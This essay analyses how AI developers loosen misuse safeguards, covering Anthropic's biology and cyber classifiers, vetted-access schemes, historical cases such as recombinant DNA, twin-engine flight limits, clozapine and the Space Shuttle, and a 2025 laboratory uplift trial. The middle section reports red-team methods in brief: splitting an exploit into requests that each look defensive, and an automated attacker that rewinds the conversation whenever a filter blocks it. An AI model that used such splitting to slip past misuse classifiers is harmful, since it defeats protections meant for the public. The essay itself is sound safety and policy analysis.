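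In July Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. Fable 5 was meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do legitimately. It also blocked a large share of low-risk dual uses as part of the safety margin. The benign category included incident response, so Lee's complaint was about false positives by Anthropic's standard.

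A developer can therefore reduce false positives in two ways. It can train the classifier to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones more reliably, which need not weaken the protection. Or it can shrink the margin, which unblocks harmless requests immediately but leaves less room for classifier errors.

### Rewriting the biology filter

On 7 August Anthropic announced a biology filter it had spent several weeks revising. Staff first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the company's name for the rules that separate permitted content from blocked content. The new version describes harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then prepared new training data that followed the revised rules.

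The rules take effect only once the classifier learns them from examples. A training set might pair a patient's question about what the viral load on a lab report means with someone else's question about how to grow more of the virus. A crude filter would block both because both mention the amount of a virus. After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful content and on dual-use research.

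In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms or study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change a loosening, but "a rewrite, not a removal".

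*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, described the 85% figure more narrowly, as the drop in blocks on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. The change helped patients and students most and did almost nothing for virologists.

Anthropic attributed the improvement to its classifier getting better at subtle distinctions. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, through what used to be the safety margin. The better classifier and the moved boundary may both have reduced false positives, and the 85% figure isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

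### What the 85% leaves out

Suppose people send 10 million harmless biology requests and 100 harmful ones. The launch filter blocks half of the harmless requests and catches 99 of the harmful ones. A revised filter blocks only 7.5% of the harmless requests, 85% fewer than the launch filter. The table compares two versions of the revised filter.

| | Launch filter | Revised filter, equally good at catching misuse | Revised filter, worse at catching misuse |
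|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total fallbacks | 5,000,099 | 750,099 | 750,090 |
| Fall in total fallbacks | – | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The worse version misses ten times as many harmful requests, but its headline figure differs by at most 0.0002 percentage points. That difference makes the worse version look slightly better, because each harmful request it misses means one fewer fallback.

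A developer might still choose the worse version over the launch filter. It avoids 4.25 million needless fallbacks but adds nine misses, or about 470,000 fallbacks avoided per additional miss. If each fallback wastes a minute, avoiding that many saves roughly four years of one person's working time per additional miss. Now suppose that a missed request has a one in a million chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people and that the fallback model could not have enabled. Each miss then causes 0.01 deaths on average, and the exchange may be worthwhile. If the chance is one in a thousand, each miss causes ten deaths on average, and the exchange clearly isn't worthwhile. Once misses rise, the developer must again estimate how likely the feared harm is, which the more accurate filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

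Fewer false positives can also help investigators. In the example, about one in 50,000 requests blocked by the launch filter was harmful, compared with about one in 7,600 for the equally good revised filter. Staff reviewing blocked requests would therefore find misuse much sooner. This matters because Anthropic's inquiry into the chikungunya project began with a blocked request.

Misses are harder to count than needless blocks because users complain when a filter stops them but rarely report an answer they should not have received. To measure misses, the developer has to send the filter harmful test requests. By the rule of three, the filter must catch about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests.

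### The miss rates that Anthropic published

Anthropic's August announcement gives no miss rate for the biology filter, before or after the change. Its only indication of how often the new version triggers on harmful content is the word "generally", and it includes no results from jailbreak attempts. Readers therefore can't tell which column of the table is more accurate.

More evidence is available for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the classifiers' recall, the share of harmful examples they flag, and says that they "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning they caught essentially everything in the test. Such a test has limited use, though, because a classifier can get worse on harder cases and still keep a perfect score.

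The attack tests are therefore more informative. In one, an automated attacker could call the model 400 times per task and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the filter stopped it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The biology announcement doesn't compare the old and new safeguards against the same attack.

Outside testers found few gaps. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, but each time a weaker model supplied the decisive part. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

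Anthropic's policy permitted each of the requests in the split task, so the classifier made no mistake when it let them through. A filter can therefore have a miss rate of zero under its own rules and still let through requests that together contribute to an attack.

The system card also reports how often the model answers plainly harmful requests and how often it refuses plainly harmless ones. These tests cover the model's own trained behaviour, without the extra classifiers.

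| Setting | Helped with harm, Fable 5 | Helped with harm, Fable 5.1 | Refused harmless requests, Fable 5 | Refused harmless requests, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer interface, no added instructions | 3.06% | 5.33% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Claude.ai, with Anthropic's instructions | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, needless refusals fell by about two fifths while harmful answers stayed level. On the developer interface, where there were already almost no needless refusals, harmful answers rose by about three quarters. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged the activity in question. Someone who saw only the refusal figures would still have called both results an improvement.

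### Why cyber blocks fell by 60%

The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines each flagged conversation, and its result and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges, including some altered to imitate jailbreaks, and kept adding attacks that automated testers invented.

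Anthropic says the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and attributes part of the drop to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The same announcement also describes the 60% as a drop in interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, which is a different measure because an intervention can be a correct block.

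The July policy was meant to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1 may now search any source code, the human-readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities. It still may not search compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version. Part of the 60% comes from allowing requests that Anthropic once meant to block, and better accuracy can't justify that loosening of the rule.

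Anthropic's capability tests do provide a justification. With safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials on a set of open-source programs, and Opus 5, which was already allowed to search source code, found them in 79.4%. But in a test on the Firefox browser, the model behind Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Allowing Fable 5.1 to find flaws therefore gives attackers little that Opus 5 doesn't, while the block on exploits covers the skill where the new model is far ahead. The weakness of this reasoning is that Anthropic also decided what Opus 5 may do, so the rules could drift from one release to the next.

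The September release of Fable 5.1 made it harder to find missed attacks that are spread over many requests. In June, Anthropic had required all customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to catch such attacks. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers return to zero data retention until it finishes a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure. These customers had asked for privacy, which is often a reasonable request.

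### Loosening without a clean record

The August change loosened a safeguard by narrowing its scope, and it drew on complaints and data about needless blocks during deployment. But Anthropic didn't justify the change by citing an absence of misuse. It didn't mention that its review of contractors' unfiltered chats had found no clear misuse, and it had known since May about most of the biological cases it would publish in September. It also wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, meaning abilities they could not get elsewhere, and cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

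Under the break-even rule, Anthropic tried to lower C, the cost of the safeguard, without changing the probability of harm, its size or the share of it that the filter prevents. With a lower C, the filter is worth keeping at a lower probability of harm. People who think the threat is serious therefore have a reason to welcome the change, provided the filter did not start missing more misuse. A new incident would not by itself show that the change was wrong.

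Anthropic could easily make a large improvement because its first filter blocked almost all of biology, including many harmless questions. Later revisions will have fewer harmless blocks to remove. Starting strict still made sense because nobody can undo the harm the filter is meant to prevent. Anthropic could learn from real traffic which harmless questions people ask while Fable 5 answered hardly any dangerous ones. A developer that starts with a narrow filter learns about its gaps when people misuse the model.

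Making a filter more accurate can't remove every false positive, because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may ask the same question. The developer then has to block both, answer both or find out who is asking.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic now runs two schemes for finding out. The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams versions of its models with fewer cyber restrictions, and the Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants, and R&D World described the biology scheme as invitation-only and limited to selected American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams can now apply for access to the company's strongest model. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme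 for cybersecurity.

An alternative to vetted access is to give defenders only a finished product, such as a patch for a flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who receives only the finished product has much less scope for misuse. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes repairs, works this way. Biology has no obvious equivalent, since a finished protein design or laboratory plan may itself be dangerous.

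The main objection to vetting is that it lets companies judge whose research is legitimate. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models is now a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that fails the vetting may lose customers to one that passes. Anthropic also has its own interest in biology. When it launched Fable 5, it said its in-house protein designers had found strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets and were investigating them. So it is choosing which other drug designers may use its best model. There is no sign that it has abused this position, but a rejected applicant would have trouble telling if it had.

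Defenders of vetting can answer that a company already makes such judgements whenever its filter blocks a request, and judges less well when it knows nothing about the person. Involving the government, as Anthropic did with its biology programme, means that the company doesn't decide alone, but it also brings in national interests. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a vaccine laboratory elsewhere couldn't use it, however good its case. Publishing the criteria, the number of rejections and the reasons for them would let outsiders check for bias, and an independent appeal would let rejected applicants challenge the decision.

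Vetting also rejects some legitimate users and approves some who would misuse the model. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may fail vetting for lack of paperwork. Checking credentials alone would probably not have exposed the chikungunya project, whose grant application listed civilian researchers. Wrongly approving someone is more serious than a classifier's mistake, because it can let that person use the strongest model for months under looser safeguards.

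## How other fields have relaxed safety rules after good experience

Anthropic's vetting schemes and narrower filters are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how they will turn out. Biologists, aviation regulators and drug regulators have also relaxed safety rules after good experience, some of them decades ago. Space Shuttle managers were also reassured by good experience before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which killed fourteen astronauts.

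### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert DNA from one species into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, the plan shocked a few scientists because SV40 causes tumours in mice and hamsters and the bacteria might escape.

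In 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. The following February, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended going ahead with most of the work under precautions. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 for research it funded. NIH banned some experiments and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary practice in a hospital laboratory, while at P4 scientists handled everything through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

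NIH loosened its rules for recombinant DNA research in December 1978. It generally lowered the required containment and exempted the experiments it considered least hazardous. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, and by 1982 it had exempted many more experiments.

The 1978 decision relied heavily on expert judgement. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists had agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH could also cite a clean record. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without any demonstrated hazard. That was good evidence against a fast, conspicuous infection, but much weaker evidence about cancers that might take twenty years to appear, and the original alarm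 had been about a tumour virus.

Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested this kind of hazard and published the results in *Science* in early 1979. They put the complete genome of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened K-12 bacteria. They then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection in a P4 laboratory. They chose polyoma because a tiny dose infects a mouse and the infection leaves antibodies in its blood, so they would very probably have noticed if the bacteria had passed on working virus.

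Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral genome infected no mice. Some preparations with two joined copies infected mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. These results were better evidence than an uneventful year in the laboratory, because the researchers had tried to cause the harm, knew how many animals they had exposed, and could reliably detect infection.

Critics still thought the relaxation was too fast. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, writing in *Nature* later in 1979, questioned whether the experiments had assessed all the risks, and thought the infections from doubled copies deserved more attention. A test of one virus in one strain also can't show what other genes would do in other bacteria. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the agreement at Falmouth was narrower than policymakers took it to be, and that scientific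 and commercial competition helped drive the loosening. The dates give the critics some support, because NIH had already relaxed the rules once by the time the polyoma results were published.

The relaxation has nevertheless held up well. Nobody has traced an epidemic to ordinary recombinant work with K-12 in more than four decades, and drug companies have used modified bacteria to make insulin for most of that time. Where NIH was less sure, its 1982 rules still required local committees to review certain experiments in advance, and some needed NIH's own approval.

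### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the pilot flies to an airport using the other engine. US airlines once had to keep these planes within 60 minutes of an airport at one-engine speed, which ruled out many ocean routes. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the agency raised the limit in steps. The table lists each step and the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns that the agency's guidance or later rules allow for it.

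| Year | Longest time from an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1977 | 60 minutes | – |
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | – |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific only | 0.02 |
| 2007 | More than 180 minutes on other remote routes | 0.01 |

The last figure comes from the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces. An airline also normally needed a year's experience with the same combination of airplane and engine before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and it needed another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180 minutes away.

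The FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires an airplane-engine combination to have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours before it can be approved based on its record. An engine that just met the 120-minute standard would shut down about 12 times in those hours, and one that just met the 180-minute standard about five times. Regulators therefore had failures to count, and engineers could examine each one and correct its cause.

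Most of these failures happened where they did little harm. The count covers all airplanes of the type worldwide, including those that never cross an ocean. A pilot who loses one engine over Kansas will normally land safely, but the shutdown is still useful evidence about how the engine would perform over the Atlantic.

Regulators can use the rate of these shutdowns to estimate the risk they fear most, losing both engines far from land. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of two engines stops during an eight-hour flight is about 0.00032. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 50 million flights, a rate too low for any airline to have confirmed by waiting for crashes.

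The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently, and sometimes they don't. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America because it had been given too little fuel, and in 2001 another landed without power on an Atlantic island after a fuel leak. The FAA considered both landings extremely lucky, and its 2007 rule requires a warning when fuel runs low. The FAA's programme also has special procedures for maintenance on both engines, since a mechanic could make the same mistake on each.

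The agency kept tracking engine shutdowns after it loosened the limit. If the shutdown rate for a type of airplane rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can withdraw the approval. It won't revoke an airline's approval because of the rate alone, since a single shutdown can put a small airline above even the strictest limit. Ten twin-engine airplanes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. But the agency may revoke the approval if it finds that several shutdowns had a common cause in how the airline runs its programme.

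Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the rate the agency had once thought the best achievable. The agency gives the extended-flight requirements much of the credit. Loosening the rules may therefore have made flying safer by giving manufacturers a strong reason to fix their engines, because airlines with more reliable engines could fly shorter routes.

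When Boeing introduced the 777, the agency created a way to approve an airplane with no service record. The manufacturer had to show that the airplane didn't have the design flaws of earlier ones, test it rigorously on the ground and in flight, and report and fix problems during its first years in service.

### Clozapine and the blood-test programme

Clozapine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in the white blood cells that fight infection. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight patients in Finland died of severe neutropenia in the 1970s, soon after the drug's launch there.

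The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests. From 2015, under the final version of the testing programme, doctors and pharmacies had to complete training, and doctors had to report test results before a pharmacy could dispense more of the drug. Patients needed a test weekly for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

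Blood tests probably save the lives of some patients taking clozapine. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) reports that 35% of the 112 known cases of severe neutropenia before the end of 1986 were fatal, compared with 3% of 585 cases by August 1997, when weekly testing was standard. Some of the fall may come from better counting, since frequent testing finds cases that would once have gone unnoticed. Citing the low death rate as a reason to stop testing would still be the mistake Ginsburg described with her umbrella, because the tests are probably part of why the rate is low. But the FDA could ask whether compulsory reporting of the results added anything to the tests.

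The FDA had an accidental experiment to help answer that question. The 2015 launch went so badly, with website faults and long telephone waits, that the FDA chose not to enforce parts of the programme for the next nine years. In any given month, between a quarter and a third of patients got clozapine without the system's authorisation. Two studies of insurance claims found that new patients had medians of 2.1 and 3.1 blood tests a month, when they should have had about four, but the FDA still found very few deaths.

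The most reliable figures came from the health system for US military veterans. FDA (2024) followed 6,488 new patients there and found that about 0.4% developed severe neutropenia in their first year, compared with the 1.3% on the original label. Neutropenia caused one death and may have contributed to another. But roughly 70% of these patients appeared to have weekly tests most of the time during the first six months, so their good results don't show what happens when testing is lax. The FDA also couldn't determine how much the programme had influenced testing.

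The harm from the programme was easier to see. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine, almost 60% said the programme's requirements had delayed treatment. Between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans may have the kind of schizophrenia that clozapine treats, but only about 148,000 people filled a prescription in 2023. Many barriers other than the programme contributed to that gap. According to a correction to the FDA's figures (FDA, 2024), exceptions to the rules helped 64,208 patients get the drug when they didn't meet every condition. Full enforcement could have interrupted or delayed their treatment.

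Delay can be dangerous, because about 5% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine made a significant suicide attempt or were hospitalized for imminent suicide risk within two years, compared with 32% on another drug. The difference is 80 in every 1,000 patients, while severe neutropenia affected about four in 1,000 veterans in a year. The two outcomes aren't equally severe and the trial patients were unusually vulnerable, but the comparison suggests that harm to people who went without the drug may have been one of this safeguard's main drawbacks.

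The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records that outside advisers decided, in separate 14 to 1 votes, that neither compulsory reporting nor compulsory training was necessary for clozapine. One dissenter suggested keeping the reporting for the first 18 weeks, when the danger is greatest. Citeline's *Beyond The REMS* reports that advisers and patient advocates thought the FDA should also have surveyed doctors who don't prescribe clozapine, because the programme may have put them off. About two thirds of the surveyed prescribers thought the benefits of certification and blood testing outweighed the drawbacks.

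The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme in February 2025 and formally ended it on 13 June. This change removed only the enforcement. The FDA (2025) said that the risk remains and that doctors should keep testing at the same intervals.

Early results suggest that access improved. Preusch and colleagues found that new prescriptions rose from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before the change to 15.0 after it. But the number of patients in their data fell, which makes the trend less certain. They did not track blood tests, neutropenia or deaths, so it isn't yet clear whether the change was safe.

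### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal these joints, but after several earlier flights engineers found that gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them. NASA kept flying the Shuttle, which had returned safely each time.

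The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a bridge is meant to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays standing.

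Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 flights before *Challenger* could not show which estimate was right, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance that all 24 would survive. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The earlier flights contained a useful warning, but only for someone who looked at all of them. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold weather made the seals dangerous. Seals had been damaged on both warm and cold flights, which seemed to weaken their argument. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Compared with the damaged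 flights, the undamaged ones were strong evidence for caution, because they had all launched at 66°F or above and the planned launch would be much colder than any before.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), explains how competent people came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-ring seals. In Vaughan's account, engineers analysed each new sign of damage, found a reason to consider it tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk through the proper procedures. Each decision then served as a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and rejects the popular story that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. By 1986, damage that would have alarmed the original designers had become an expected result of a flight.

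Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the Shuttle's wing. The Shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, although the original specifications allowed no debris to hit the Shuttle. Because the earlier strikes had done only minor damage, NASA had come to treat foam mainly as a maintenance problem.

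The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan's account puts too much weight on culture and too little on power, and there is good evidence for this objection. Thiokol's engineers recommended against the launch. After NASA officials objected, a senior Thiokol manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. It seems more likely that people saw the danger and were overruled than that they could no longer see it.

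The phrase is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers in every complex programme accept some departures from the original design, and many prove harmless. NIH also came to accept experiments it had once thought needed strict containment. The cases differ in how each body reached its decision. NIH could cite a test of the feared mechanism, and the aviation agency compared engines with a rate it had set in advance. NASA had no comparable limit on seal damage, and after each safe landing it accepted damage it had not expected.

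Feynman thought much better of the group that checked the Shuttle's software. It tested every change as if the program were new and treated any error found late as serious. Managers had suggested cutting back these expensive tests because the software kept passing them. Feynman opposed this because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

### What is different about AI

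People who misuse AI look for places where nobody is watching, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did after Anthropic's bans, whereas engines fail by accident, whether or not anyone is counting. The recombinant DNA debate was also mainly about accidents. The experts at Falmouth considered whether K-12 could become dangerous by mistake, so their conclusion is of little use in judging the risk from someone who deliberately starts with a more dangerous microbe.

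AI models also change much faster than drugs or airplanes. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, and the aviation agency approves a particular combination of airplane and engine. A popular AI model probably gets 250,000 hours of use in a day, while a fleet of 100 twin-engine airliners takes about four months to accumulate that many engine-hours. But that record may not carry over to the next AI model. Boeing could get the 777 approved without a service record because engineers understood how earlier airplanes had failed and could check for those faults. AI developers can't yet check a new model for dangerous abilities with the same confidence.

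The hardest difference to overcome is that the worst AI harms have no known base rate to compare with. The FDA knew roughly how many clozapine patients would develop severe neutropenia, and the aviation agency knew how often engines shut down. An AI developer can count fraud and sexualised images in a similar way because they are common enough. It can also count the biological weapons requests its filters block, but nobody knows what share of those would have led to an attack, so it can't estimate attacks from blocked requests the way crashes can be estimated from engine shutdowns.

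## Which evidence would justify loosening

One position is that a developer may loosen a safeguard if it has evidence of a kind specified in advance, but that a period without incidents isn't enough by itself. Versions of this view appear in work on company safety frameworks, treaties and laboratory trials. Some people would give a clean record more weight, and others want safeguards that can only be tightened.

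### What a developer has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three common kinds. An inability argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing, a control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try.

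Inability and control arguments matter most for misuse by people. A developer that wants to remove its biology filter mainly needs an inability argument. One that wants to narrow the filter can use a control argument, but it has to show that the narrower filter works. A clean record alone is weak evidence for either argument.

The study recommends writing safety rules as if-then pairs. If a measure of danger passes a set level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching level. Read in reverse, such a pair gives a condition for loosening. To set the levels, a developer must first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on this. Until a company states its limit, outsiders can't easily tell a justified loosening from a drop in standards.

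### Finke's exit conditions

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks a similar question about a treaty. If the NATO countries and China agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, they would need to know when to raise the cap. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

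Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risk has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake are trying to satisfy it on paper.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how far it leaves countries free to change their minds.
- Verifiability is how easily everyone can agree that it has been met.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in past treaties.

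Finke ranks them in that order of importance. Sovereignty matters less for one company's filter, but accuracy and verifiability conflict there too. For example, anyone can check whether two years have passed, but that is weak evidence about the danger.

Finke considers an absence of AI-related incidents as a condition for relaxing the cap, but calls it "weak evidence" that relaxing the cap is more appropriate than people had thought. Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, safe years under the cap don't show that development without it would be safe, which is the same problem as with Ginsburg's umbrella. Finke's summary table still rates this condition "medium" for accuracy, above a fixed time limit and below progress in preparing for the risks. The table rates its verifiability "high", which seems generous, since Finke notes that people may disagree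 about whether an AI system caused an incident. A company judging its own record could also make this condition seem met by not looking very hard for incidents.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, AI that escapes human control, and severe disruption to society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, but does give someone the job of deciding and set a deadline. A developer could also assign that job and set a deadline when it adds a safeguard.

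### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| No reported incidents | The harm isn't both frequent and conspicuous | Whether anyone tried, or whether the safeguard stopped them |
| An active search that finds nothing | Misuse that the search could detect is rare among current users | How people would behave under a looser rule |
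| Comparison with unsafeguarded use | How much misuse the safeguard prevents | What would happen with very different users or models |
| A controlled trial of uplift | Whether the model makes people better at a dangerous task | Whether anyone will attempt it |
| An adversarial test of the loosened system | How hard it is to get past the remaining safeguards | Whether the answers would be enough to cause harm |
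| A change in the world that removes the threat | The old route to harm no longer works | Whether a later model opens another route |

Controlled trials and adversarial tests are stronger evidence than a clean record because researchers arrange the attempts themselves, so they know how many there were and how each one ended. A change in the world can be stronger still, because it lowers the danger regardless of what misusers intend or how well they hide. This order isn't strict, since Anthropic's review of chats by 50,000 contractors probably revealed more than a trial with ten people would.

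### The laboratory trial of 2025

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

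Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants got a goal, an equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

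| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and that difference was significant. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step.

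The main result is very uncertain because only nine people finished the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices can finish with the internet alone, the share who can finish with AI could be between about 1.6% and 17%. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting 18.8% to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

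Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned one. It is decent evidence that these models didn't make the average novice five times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out that they helped.

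The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder. But participants could work only during four-hour sessions, and many used the models poorly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well.

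### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, the result might stay reassuring as models improve, because a better model would still give its advice in text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation by re-examining the participants' chats and notebooks.

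In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, which takes no manual skill, and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them made the correct product, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the hands-on work was 41%.

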